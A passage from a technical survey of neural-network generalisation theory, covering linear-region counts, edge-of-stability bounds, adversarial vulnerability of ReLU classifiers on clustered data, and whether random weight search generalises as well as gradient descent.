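Networks with fewer regions had smaller generalisation gaps (differences between training and test error). The correlation was 0.98 within each of the three architectures and 0.93 across them. On ImageNet, the correlation for nine architectures ranged from 0.78 for VGG19 to 0.97 for a small RegNet. The correlation also stayed high for networks trained with Adam and for region counts in spaces of two to five dimensions.

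Larger steps and smaller batches both gave fewer regions. This agrees with the idea that large steps exclude complicated functions, but a correlation across training settings can't show that fewer regions cause better generalisation. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also reduced the generalisation gap by more than the fall in the region count would predict, so the count alone doesn't determine the gap.

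The correlation also developed late. Li and colleagues followed ResNet18 during training and averaged the results over the settings:

| Epoch | Correlation | Average region count | Generalisation gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.13 | – |
| 20 | −0.53 | 3.14 | 11.2 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 3.02 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 3.10 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 3.25 | 30.4 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 3.26 | 31.6 |

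At epoch 20, the settings with more regions tended to have smaller gaps. From epoch 40 to epoch 200, the average gap more than quadrupled, while the average region count rose only from 3.02 to 3.26. The count is therefore useful for comparing finished networks, but its average is a poor guide to how the gap changes during a run.

A count near 3.3 is also close to the minimum average of about 1.9. Two random CIFAR-10 images have different classes about 90% of the time. A network that classifies both correctly needs at least two regions on the segment between them if their classes differ, and at least one if the classes are the same.

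### A bound on the region count

For a simpler model, Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the count that decreases as step size increases. The model has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases and output weights fixed at 1 or −1, and it is trained on two classes with the squared loss. The proof has two lemmas and uses A(x), the number of neurons active on input x.

**Few active neurons mean few regions.** The segment from xₐ to x_b passes through at most A(xₐ) + A(x_b) + 2 regions. Along the segment, each neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the neuron switches on or off at most once. A neuron that switches is active at exactly one end, so there are at most A(xₐ) + A(x_b) switches. Between switches, the output is linear and crosses zero at most once, so k switches allow at most k + 1 crossings and k + 2 regions.

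**Many active neurons mean a sharp loss.** If there are N training examples and every input has length at least r, then

sharpness ≥ (r²/N²) · Σᵢ A(xᵢ)

For one example, each active neuron contributes ‖xᵢ‖² to the curvature in the steepest direction, so the total is at least r²A(xᵢ). The loss is an average over N examples, so each example's contribution is divided by N. The sharpness of the loss is at least the sharpness of any one contribution, and therefore at least the average of those sharpnesses, which introduces the second factor of 1/N.

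Together, the lemmas show that the average count over pairs of training points is at most 2 + (2N/r²) × sharpness. At the edge of stability the sharpness is about 2/η, so the bound is approximately

2 + 4N/(r²η)

The theorem assumes that training reaches the edge of stability and doesn't prove it.

The bound is far above the measured counts. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. If we scale the pixel values to have variance 1, the average squared length of an image is about 3,072. Using this average for r² gives a bound of about 650 with a step size of 0.1 and about 65,000 with a step size of 0.001. Using the squared length of the shortest image instead would give higher bounds. The measured average counts settled near 3.3 for ResNet18 and ranged from about 2 to 20 across architectures.

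Li and colleagues note that the factor N is unavoidable in the worst case, where N points lie on a line with alternating labels, but conjecture that more structured data would permit a better bound. Their experiments also differ from the model in depth, batch size and the use of a step size that shrank during each run. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect of larger steps, but it doesn't explain why the measured counts are so low.

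### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch, so its steps can differ even from the same weights. Mulayoff and colleagues proved that sharpness ≤ 2/η is still necessary for stability, because on average the steps follow ordinary gradient descent. The condition is also sufficient for full-batch training, but it may not be for small batches.

Suppose a loss with one weight, θ, is the average of the losses on two examples, which have curvatures 0 and 20 and are both minimized at θ = 0. The average curvature is 10, so full-batch training is stable up to η = 0.2. With η = 0.15 and one random example per step, each step multiplies θ by either 1 or −2. The size of θ never falls, and it doubles about half the time. To keep the average of θ² from growing, η must be at most 0.1. Batch noise therefore excludes minima at which the curvature differs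 strongly between examples.

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) connects these stability conditions to how strongly the network's output depends on its input. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change to the weights can have the same effect as a small change to the input. A minimum that is flat in the weights therefore limits the output's gradient with respect to the input. The paper also shows that stochastic gradient descent tends to limit higher moments of the gradient noise, which are averages of its higher powers. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) likewise treats the preference for stable minima as a form of regularisation.

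A stability condition excludes some minima but doesn't identify the one that training reaches. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) identifies it for a much simpler model, a network with no activation function in which each layer multiplies each input coordinate by a separate weight. The paper proves that, for any number of layers, both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent converge to a perfect fit if the steps are small enough. Both reach the solution that gradient flow would reach from somewhat different initial weights, and how different these weights are depends on the step sizes and the path of training.

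With two layers, one can write the coefficient of a single input as u² − v². If s is the derivative of the loss with respect to this coefficient and η is the step size, a gradient step multiplies u by 1 − 2ηs and v by 1 + 2ηs. Gradient flow keeps the product uv constant, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²s². Finite steps therefore act like smaller initial weights, which in these networks favour solutions that use few inputs. With small batches, s varies from step to step, so uv can keep shrinking even when s averages close to zero.

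These networks compute linear functions and have no region borders, so the result doesn't show how batch noise moves the borders of a ReLU network. For homogeneous ReLU networks late in training, Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem links stochastic gradient descent to the same margin problem as gradient flow. Neither result explains why smaller batches gave fewer same-label regions in the image classifiers.

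### Which examples benefit from the edge of stability

The edge of stability also affects how quickly a network learns different parts of its training data. Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

- inliers, which are close to the average image of their class;
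- boundary points, whose nearest neighbours are a mixture of both classes;
- input-outliers, which the researchers made by moving images far away from the other class;
- output-outliers, which are typical images with the wrong label.

When the sharpness first reached 2/η, the run was split into two copies. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability. The other used half the step size, which doubled the limit to 4/η, so its sharpness was below the limit for a while. The copies were compared at equal values of step size times number of steps.

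The copy at the edge learned both kinds of outlier faster, and the inliers and boundary points more slowly. A group benefited if its gradient pointed along the steepest direction of the loss and stayed large. When the input-outliers were moved equally far but in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up with the steepest direction, and the advantage largely disappeared.

With the cross-entropy loss, the gradients of correctly classified images shrank as the network became confident, so only the mislabelled images then had the advantage. Staying at the edge of stability can therefore make a classifier trained with this loss fit wrong labels faster, although Mulayoff and colleagues' bound for the squared loss would suggest the opposite.

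The effect on the decision boundary depended on which group dominated the steepest direction. For cats and dogs, the boundary points dominated it, and the copy at the edge classified adversarial versions of 50 test images near the boundary more accurately. When the researchers moved the input-outliers further out so that they dominated, the copy with the smaller step size did better. Each robustness comparison used one random seed. In the training experiments, which used five seeds, the trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimisers but weakened as the number of classes grew.

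## Why a trained boundary can pass close to the data

Trained classifiers are often vulnerable to adversarial examples, even ones that a person could hardly tell from the original input. This is compatible with the idea that training favours large margins, because the theorem for homogeneous networks concerns the parameter-space margin, and the boundary can be close to the data even when that margin is large.

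### Distant clusters with a nearby boundary

Suppose the data form k clusters in d dimensions. Their centres μ₁, …, μₖ are perpendicular to each other and have length √d, and half belong to each class. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, each centre is 100 units from the origin and about 141 units from every other centre. A boundary midway between the clusters would be about 71 units from each centre.

Now classify an input x by the sign of

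s(x) = (1/d) · Σⱼ yⱼ μⱼ·x

where yⱼ is 1 for a positive cluster and −1 for a negative one. At a centre μᵢ, only the ith term is non-zero, so the score is yᵢ and the prediction is right. But the slope of s has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so the boundary is only √(d/k) = 10 units from each centre.

We can reach the boundary from a positive centre by moving 1 unit away from each of the 50 positive centres and 1 unit towards each of the 50 negative ones. Each movement lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it from 1 to 0. The 100 directions are perpendicular, so the total distance is √100 = 10. With 1,000 clusters, the boundary would be about 3 units from each centre, even though the centres would be just as far apart.

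Random noise changes the score much less. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to each of the 10,000 coordinates moves the input about 100 units but typically changes the score by only about 0.1, because the noise is almost perpendicular to the slope. The classifier can therefore be almost perfect on noisy test data even though a deliberate change a tenth as long as the noise flips its prediction.

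### Why small weights favour the nearby boundary

Three networks with one hidden layer can all give scores of 1 and −1 at the centres:

- The summed network has two neurons. The weights of one point along the sum of the positive centres, and those of the other along the sum of the negative centres.
- The separate network has one neuron for each centre and no biases.
- The thresholded network also has one neuron for each centre, but with a negative bias, so that the neuron switches on only when the input is more than halfway along the centre's direction.

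| Network | Squared norm of the weights | Parameter-space margin | Distance from a centre to where the output reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Separate | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Thresholded | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |

The summed network has the largest parameter-space margin and the boundary closest to the data. Its weights are small because each neuron handles 50 clusters. The thresholded network needs large biases because the inputs are long. If we rescaled the inputs so that the centres had length 1, the thresholded network's squared norm would be 16 times that of the summed network instead of about 700 times, but the order of the three networks would stay the same.

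Separate neurons hardly help without a threshold, because small movements towards the 50 negative centres switch on 50 neurons, and their outputs add up. A threshold keeps those neurons off.

For training points at the centres, the summed and separate networks both satisfy the KKT conditions if we leave biases out of the model, but the thresholded network can't satisfy them. The conditions set the bias of neuron j to vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢ, summed over the examples on which it is active. If a neuron is active only on examples of the class it supports, this bias is positive, but thresholding requires a negative bias.

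### Every KKT point on clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that for data of this kind, every KKT point of the margin problem generalises well and has a boundary close to the data. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, and it can have any width. The clusters are Gaussian, with standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. The centres have length √d but need not be exactly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the condition is

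k · (p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10

The training set must contain at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster, and its size also has a very large upper limit. Both classes must contain a fixed share of the clusters.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, a KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly. But a change to the input of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips almost all of those predictions. A thresholded network with k neurons also classifies the data correctly, and flipping its prediction takes a change longer than √d/8. So robust networks exist, but when k is large, gradient flow that reaches an average loss below 1/n on n training examples doesn't converge to them.

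The proof does not depend on which KKT point training reaches. The network can classify every cluster correctly only if the neurons with positive output weights together have a large component along every positive centre, and the other neurons together have one along every negative centre. The output at typical inputs stays bounded, but it changes quickly when the input moves in all k directions at once, as in the summed network.

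The harmful direction is therefore the same, apart from its sign, for every example and every KKT point. Frei and colleagues connect this to the observations that a single change can fool a real network on many images and that a change designed for one network often fools others. Making the network wider or starting from different weights doesn't help if training still reaches the required loss.

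The conditions are strict at ordinary sizes. In the example with 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, σ can be at most about 0.002. With σ = 1, even two perpendicular clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. The conditions also make the data linearly separable with high probability. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds with many more clusters, when no linear classifier would work.

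*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) contains an earlier theorem about changes to the training examples themselves. That theorem assumes the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, which requires fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues assume only that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, so their result allows much larger training sets and extends to new inputs.

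### Feature averaging

The KKT results describe the limit of infinite training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that a network can approach the summed solution after a finite number of gradient descent steps. They used the logistic loss, perpendicular centres and a network with one hidden layer. Half the output weights were positive and half negative, and training changed only the hidden weights and biases.

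Training starts from very small weights. After one step, every neuron with a positive output weight is active on every positive training example, and stays so throughout the period the theorem covers, so every positive cluster contributes to each of these neurons. If an example has a lower score than the others, the logistic loss gives it a larger gradient, and its score catches up. The clusters therefore contribute almost equally, and each neuron's weights approach a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The weights of the other neurons likewise approach a multiple of the sum of the negative centres.

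Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this outcome for gradient flow from small initial weights. Li and colleagues proved it for a slightly different setting, but their proof requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions and k⁷ examples. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion. The proof also requires a very small step size and very small initial weights.

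Their experiments show averaging at much more ordinary sizes. They generated 1,000 examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and trained a network with ten hidden neurons for 100 steps. When they grouped the clusters into two classes of five, each neuron's weights made similar angles with all five cluster centres of its class. The averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, with centres of unequal length and with centres that were not quite perpendicular. It depended on a small step size and small initial weights.

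For a test on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new layers. They used the average activation for each original class as a cluster centre. The weights again lined up about equally with the five centres in each group. This shows that averaging can occur with features from real images. It doesn't show whether averaging occurs in the earlier layers, because those were not retrained.

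### Finer labels

Li and colleagues then gave the network a separate label for each cluster and proved that gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster centre. To predict the original two classes, they converted the cluster scores to probabilities with a softmax and added up the probabilities in each class. The resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible order because the clusters are only about √(2d) apart.

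Other networks can also fit the finer labels. Li and colleagues constructed one that predicts every cluster correctly, but in which each neuron's weights combine its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. A change to the input of order √(d/k) flips this network's two-class predictions. The trained network's robustness therefore comes from the finer labels together with the implicit bias of gradient descent.

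In the experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 features, training with ten labels gave weights that each lined up mainly with one centre. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two classes were odd and even digits. Under PGD attacks, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate on the two-class task than those trained with two. This agrees with the theory, but the finer labels could also have changed these networks in other ways.

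In these attacks, the researchers added the ten scores within each class, without the softmax. For the exact centres in their synthetic data, this would place the boundary about 23 units away, compared with 18 for the summed network and 39 for a boundary midway between the clusters. Most of the advantage in the theorem thus depends on the softmax, which reduces the effect of many small changes, as a threshold does.

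Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has already modified, can also produce separate features. On the synthetic data, it worked best when the attack could move inputs by 40 units, close to half the distance between the centres. The network learned partly separate features, but they were less distinct than with finer labels, and the network was slightly less robust. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found that the choice of optimiser or architecture can strongly affect the robustness that adversarial training achieves, so implicit bias still has an influence even when the loss is designed for robustness.

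### An activation function that leads to robustness

Min and Vidal kept the two class labels and changed the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU replaces relu(w·x) with

relu(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

When p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1, so a neuron responds much more weakly to inputs that are not closely aligned with its weights.

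This changes how neurons turn early in training. Suppose a neuron's weights lie between two positive centres, at cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 to them. During early alignment, the gradient turns the weights towards a combination of the centres:

- When p = 1, the two centres count equally, so the neuron turns towards their average.
- When p = 2, they count in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. The neuron already points in that direction, so it doesn't turn.
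- When p = 3, they count in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

Separate neurons also need smaller weights when p = 3. For 50 perpendicular positive centres of length 1, giving each centre a score of 1 with p = 1 requires a total |v|‖w‖ of at least about 7 for one averaged neuron and 50 for separate neurons. With p = 3, the minimum is about 354 for the averaged neuron but still 50 for the separate ones. A preference for small weights can therefore lead to either kind of boundary, depending on the activation function.

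A higher power also reduces the effect of many small changes to the input. If the input moves by 0.01 towards each of 50 negative centres, their neurons' total output is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 with p = 1, but 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005 with p = 3. Min and Vidal proved that if the centres have length 1 and the noise is low enough, a classifier with separate neurons and p of at least 2 withstands changes of up to about 0.71. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, this scales to 71 units, which is the distance to a boundary midway between the clusters.

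Min and Vidal proved these robustness results for classifiers they had constructed. They also proved part of the argument about how neurons turn, and conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights would find the separate solution when p was at least 3 but not too large. In an experiment with ten clusters and 2,000 hidden neurons, stochastic gradient descent learned average directions with p = 1 and all ten centres with p = 3. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), Min and Vidal later proved that for perpendicular Gaussian clusters, gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples.

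The activation also helped on real images, though the theory doesn't fully explain why. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using Adam and initial weights of ordinary size. Networks with a higher p were more robust and slightly more accurate on unmodified images. Their neurons hadn't learned individual digits, but the hidden activations varied in more directions than in the ReLU network. Min and Vidal conjecture that this variety improved robustness.

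### Features and directions that the network doesn't use

Feature averaging combines all the features that predict the class, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks can also rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others. This can also bring the boundary close to the data. Suppose two measurements each determine the class, and the nearest values from opposite classes differ by 2 in one measurement and by 100 in the other. If a network uses only the measurement with the smaller gap, its boundary is at most 1 unit from some of the data, however wide the other gap is.

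Li and colleagues describe feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias too, because adding features is simpler than detecting each one separately. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, and their results suggest that how strongly a network relies on simple features also depends on the optimiser.

The distance to the boundary also depends on the direction in which we measure it. For the classifier s, with 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, the distances from a positive centre are:

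| Direction of movement | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| Away from all positive centres and towards all negative ones, equally | 10 |
| Straight towards one negative centre | 71 |
| Towards the origin | 100 |
| A random line through the centre | typically about 1,000 |
| Perpendicular to all the centres | never reaches it |

In 2020, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the distance from the data to the boundary along different directions in trained networks. The boundary was far away along directions the networks didn't use. A network can therefore have a small input-space margin even when the boundary is far away in most directions, so robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate changes.

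### When the limit is robust but training is slow

Even if the limit of training has the largest possible input-space margin, gradient descent may approach it slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for the network

f(x) = relu(w₁x + b₁) − relu(w₂x + b₂)

with a negative training point at −1, a positive one at 1 and the exponential loss. The output weights stay fixed. Once the average loss is below 0.5, both points are on the correct side, and with small enough steps, gradient descent eventually moves the boundary to 0, the best position.

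Each neuron ends up active on only one of the two points. The boundary is then at

x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. The distance from the boundary to its best position therefore shrinks only as 1/log t, unless the initial weights happen to make the constant zero. Linear classifiers have the same rate, but it wasn't obvious that a ReLU network would too, because its biases might have let the boundary move quickly even while its weights grew slowly.

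For example, suppose training starts from relu(x) − relu(0.5 − x) with a step size of 0.1. The boundary starts at 0.25, moves to about 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.033 after 10,000, and is still at about 0.015 after 100 million. In simulations with several common ways of choosing the initial weights, Smorodinsky and colleagues also saw slow convergence, often slower than their bound.

The boundary can be far from the data even when the rate is slow. In this example, after 10,000 steps, its distance from the nearer training point is 97% of the largest possible. The delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues observed in image classifiers also suggests that long training can move a boundary away from the data. But for the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, even infinitely long training of a ReLU network leaves the boundary much closer to the data than necessary.

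## Whether the architecture or gradient descent does the selecting

In most of the explanations so far, the training procedure selects one of the many boundaries that fit the data. A rival account gives the procedure a much smaller role. If most weight settings that fit the data compute similar, simple functions, almost any search that reaches a fit would find a similar boundary.

### Shares of parameter space

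A function's share of parameter space is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it, so it depends on the distribution they are drawn from, such as the one used for initialisation. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up a much larger share of parameter space than those that don't. They call this the volume hypothesis.

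*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the volume hypothesis through a procedure called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. This is equivalent to drawing at random from the weights that fit, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that guess and check generalises well.

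Even in a tiny model, some labellings have a larger share of random parameter draws than others. A linear classifier wx + b can label the inputs −1, 0 and 1 in six ways. If w and b are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and the same variance, each of the two constant labellings has a share of 1/4, and each of the four labellings in which the label changes once has a share of 1/8.

Surplus neurons widen the differences between functions' shares of the possible parameter settings. Suppose a network has one input and ten hidden neurons, each with an incoming weight, a bias and an output weight, and all 30 numbers are drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1. If a function needs only one neuron, the network computes it whenever that neuron's three numbers are right and the other nine output weights are zero. The remaining 18 numbers can take any value, so the function's share is at least 3⁻¹²,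 or about 1 in 530,000. For a function that needs all ten neurons, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 3⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴.

A large share helps a function to be learned from few examples. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. If the true function has share p, guess and check returns such a network with probability at most 0.9ⁿ/p. For the one-neuron function and 200 examples, this bound is about 0.04%. For the ten-neuron function, using its guaranteed share, the same bound requires about 390 examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this kind of argument to earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. They regard the preference for simple functions as more basic than good generalisation, which also depends on the data the network is later given.

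Counting works for weights that take a few discrete values, but a real-valued output weight is exactly zero with probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get round this by showing that the small network's function survives when every weight of the larger network moves slightly. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from those that fit the data. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong is at most about

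wdWD / n

where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has about 10 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, wdWD is only 300,000.

Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, they can reduce the bound to about Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network of width 1,000 with 1% of its labels wrong, the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

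### What untrained networks compute

Valle-Pérez, Louis and Camargo reported in 2019 that the share of parameter space that produces a given function varies by orders of magnitude between functions. According to Pakman and colleagues, this evidence supports an exponential relation, in which a function's share falls as its shortest description gets longer. Mingard and colleagues found a similar decay in 2025, and found that settings which weaken the preference for simple functions harm generalisation. In 2021 they had argued that, among the functions that fit the training data, stochastic gradient descent finds each one roughly in proportion to its share, but their argument relied on strong assumptions such as infinite width.

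In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the preference in the architecture. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, computed the output on a grid of points, and split that surface into waves. Their main measure of complexity was the waves' average frequency, weighted by strength. They also measured how much a standard compression algorithm could shorten the list of outputs.

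Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, and width, depth and weight size had little effect on this. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations computed much more complex functions as their depth or weights increased. For example, multiplying a single ReLU neuron's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape, while sin(10x) oscillates ten times as fast as sin(x). Skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, biased networks towards simpler functions, while multiplying hidden values together, as attention does, biased them towards more complex ones.

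These preferences carried over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained classifiers to add several integers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three values of M but generalised only for the largest. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations' inputs.

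This is good evidence that the architecture affects which boundary training finds. It doesn't show that gradient descent is unimportant, because gradient descent trained every network in the comparison. Teney and colleagues say their results don't invalidate the work on gradient descent's implicit bias, and that gradient descent can reach complex functions that random draws would almost never produce.

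### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is a network's tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Although it occurs during training, gradient descent may not be its only cause.

Jin and Montúfar's result for the kernel regime shows how the effects of the architecture and gradient descent are connected. After t steps, the network approximates a smoothing spline whose penalty on squared curvature is proportional to 1/t. For a wave of frequency k, the squared second derivative is k⁴ times the square of the wave itself, so if the data are dense and evenly spread, a smoothing spline with penalty λ keeps about 1/(1 + λk⁴) of the wave's height. With λ = 1/t in suitable units of time, the network has learned half of the wave at t = k⁴, which is 1 for k = 1, 16 for k = 2 and 10,000 for k = 10.

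The factor k⁴ comes from the ReLU neurons and how the initial weights spread those neurons' borders. If we replace the network with a sum of sine waves of fixed frequencies and train only their strengths, gradient descent learns all the frequencies at the same rate on the same dense data. Gradient descent makes learning gradual, but the architecture determines how fast each frequency is learned.

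Teney and colleagues designed a network to have no preferred frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they call it practically useless because it lacks any preference for simplicity.

The order of learning can determine the final boundary when a slow function and a fast one both fit the data. For example, sin(0.5πx) and sin(2.5πx) are equal at every integer. If all the training inputs are integers, a network that learns the slow wave first has no error left to push it towards the fast one. At x = 0.5 the slow wave is 0.71 and the fast one is −0.71, so classifiers that use the sign of each wave predict opposite classes.

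### Random search against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis directly. In a small example, they deliberately trained networks to fit 11 training points while failing on five test points, which showed that bad solutions existed even though ordinary training didn't find them. They then used guess and check to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with between 2 and 32 training images. The network was a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, with over 10,000 parameters. Guess and check had test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

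The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. At chance accuracy, fitting 32 binary labels would take about 4 billion attempts on average, and fitting 30 labels from ten classes would take 10³⁰. Chiang and colleagues also tried other gradient-free searches, which could handle 100 to 1,000 examples, and again found accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had earlier reported that, on a larger network, 11 methods with gradients and two without all generalised far better than a linear model. The gradient-free searches broaden the evidence that generalisation doesn't depend on gradients, but they don't sample uniformly from the weights that fit the data, and each could have its own implicit bias.

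Teney and colleagues add that Chiang's results hold with a different loss function but not with the network that has no preferred frequency. This supports the idea that random search succeeds because of the architecture.

In 2024, Peleg and Hein argued that the apparent tie resulted from how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In their own experiments, also with up to 32 training images, guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent. Widening the networks improved generalisation with gradient descent but not with guess and check.

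Pakman and colleagues reached larger training sets by estimating the number of weight settings at each level of accuracy instead of waiting for random guesses to succeed. They used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. Their algorithm, Wang–Landau sampling, flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate, g, of the number of settings with each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this exceeds 1. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which pushes the search towards combinations it has visited less. Once it visits them all about equally often, g shows which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit every training image.

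The smallest network had about 76,000 weights. The table gives its test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
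| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

For all three architectures, the gap was 21 to 30 points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who found in 2026 that typical fitting networks often did as well as trained ones when training sets were larger.

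The conclusion depends partly on how one measures gradient descent's advantage. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in percentage points also has less room to be large once gradient descent is close to 90% accurate.

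Even 600 images is only 1% of the MNIST training set, and the longest runs took almost four weeks. The "gradient descent" in this comparison is Adam with a method for training binary weights, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

### What happens as width and depth grow

Alexander and colleagues proved results on both sides of this question for matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network's output is the product of several weight matrices. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The test error measures how well the recovered matrix predicts measurements that the training data give no information about.

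A two-by-two example shows why width and depth have opposite effects. Suppose the true matrix has rank one, so that its second row is a multiple of its first, and the training data reveal three entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

The missing entry must be 6 for the matrix to have rank one. In a very wide factorisation with random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many small terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. If guess and check keeps only the draws that match the three known entries, the fourth is as likely to be near −6 as near 6. In a very deep factorisation, the product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one. Draws that match the three known entries therefore usually have a fourth entry near 6.

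As the width k grows, the probability that guess and check achieves a low test error approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the training data. This holds for activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), including linear and tanh, and with Gaussian weights the difference is of order 1/√k. By contrast, for two layers, linear activations and suitable measurements, an existing theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small initial weights generalises well at any width. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

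For a linear network of depth d and a true matrix of rank one, the probability that guess and check fits the data but generalises poorly is of order 1/d. This theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which measurements of single entries don't do, and that the random weights are rescaled so that their product has a fixed size.

In experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased. The pattern also held for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Alexander and colleagues couldn't test ordinary ReLU, because it set so many matrix entries to zero that guess and check took too many draws.

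Madhow and Wang's bound for ReLU networks is compatible with the width theorem. The bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed number of examples it also stops guaranteeing anything as the network gets wider. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width improved random sampling in five of six comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The effect of width on random search in ReLU classifiers is therefore unsettled.

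### One architecture, several boundaries

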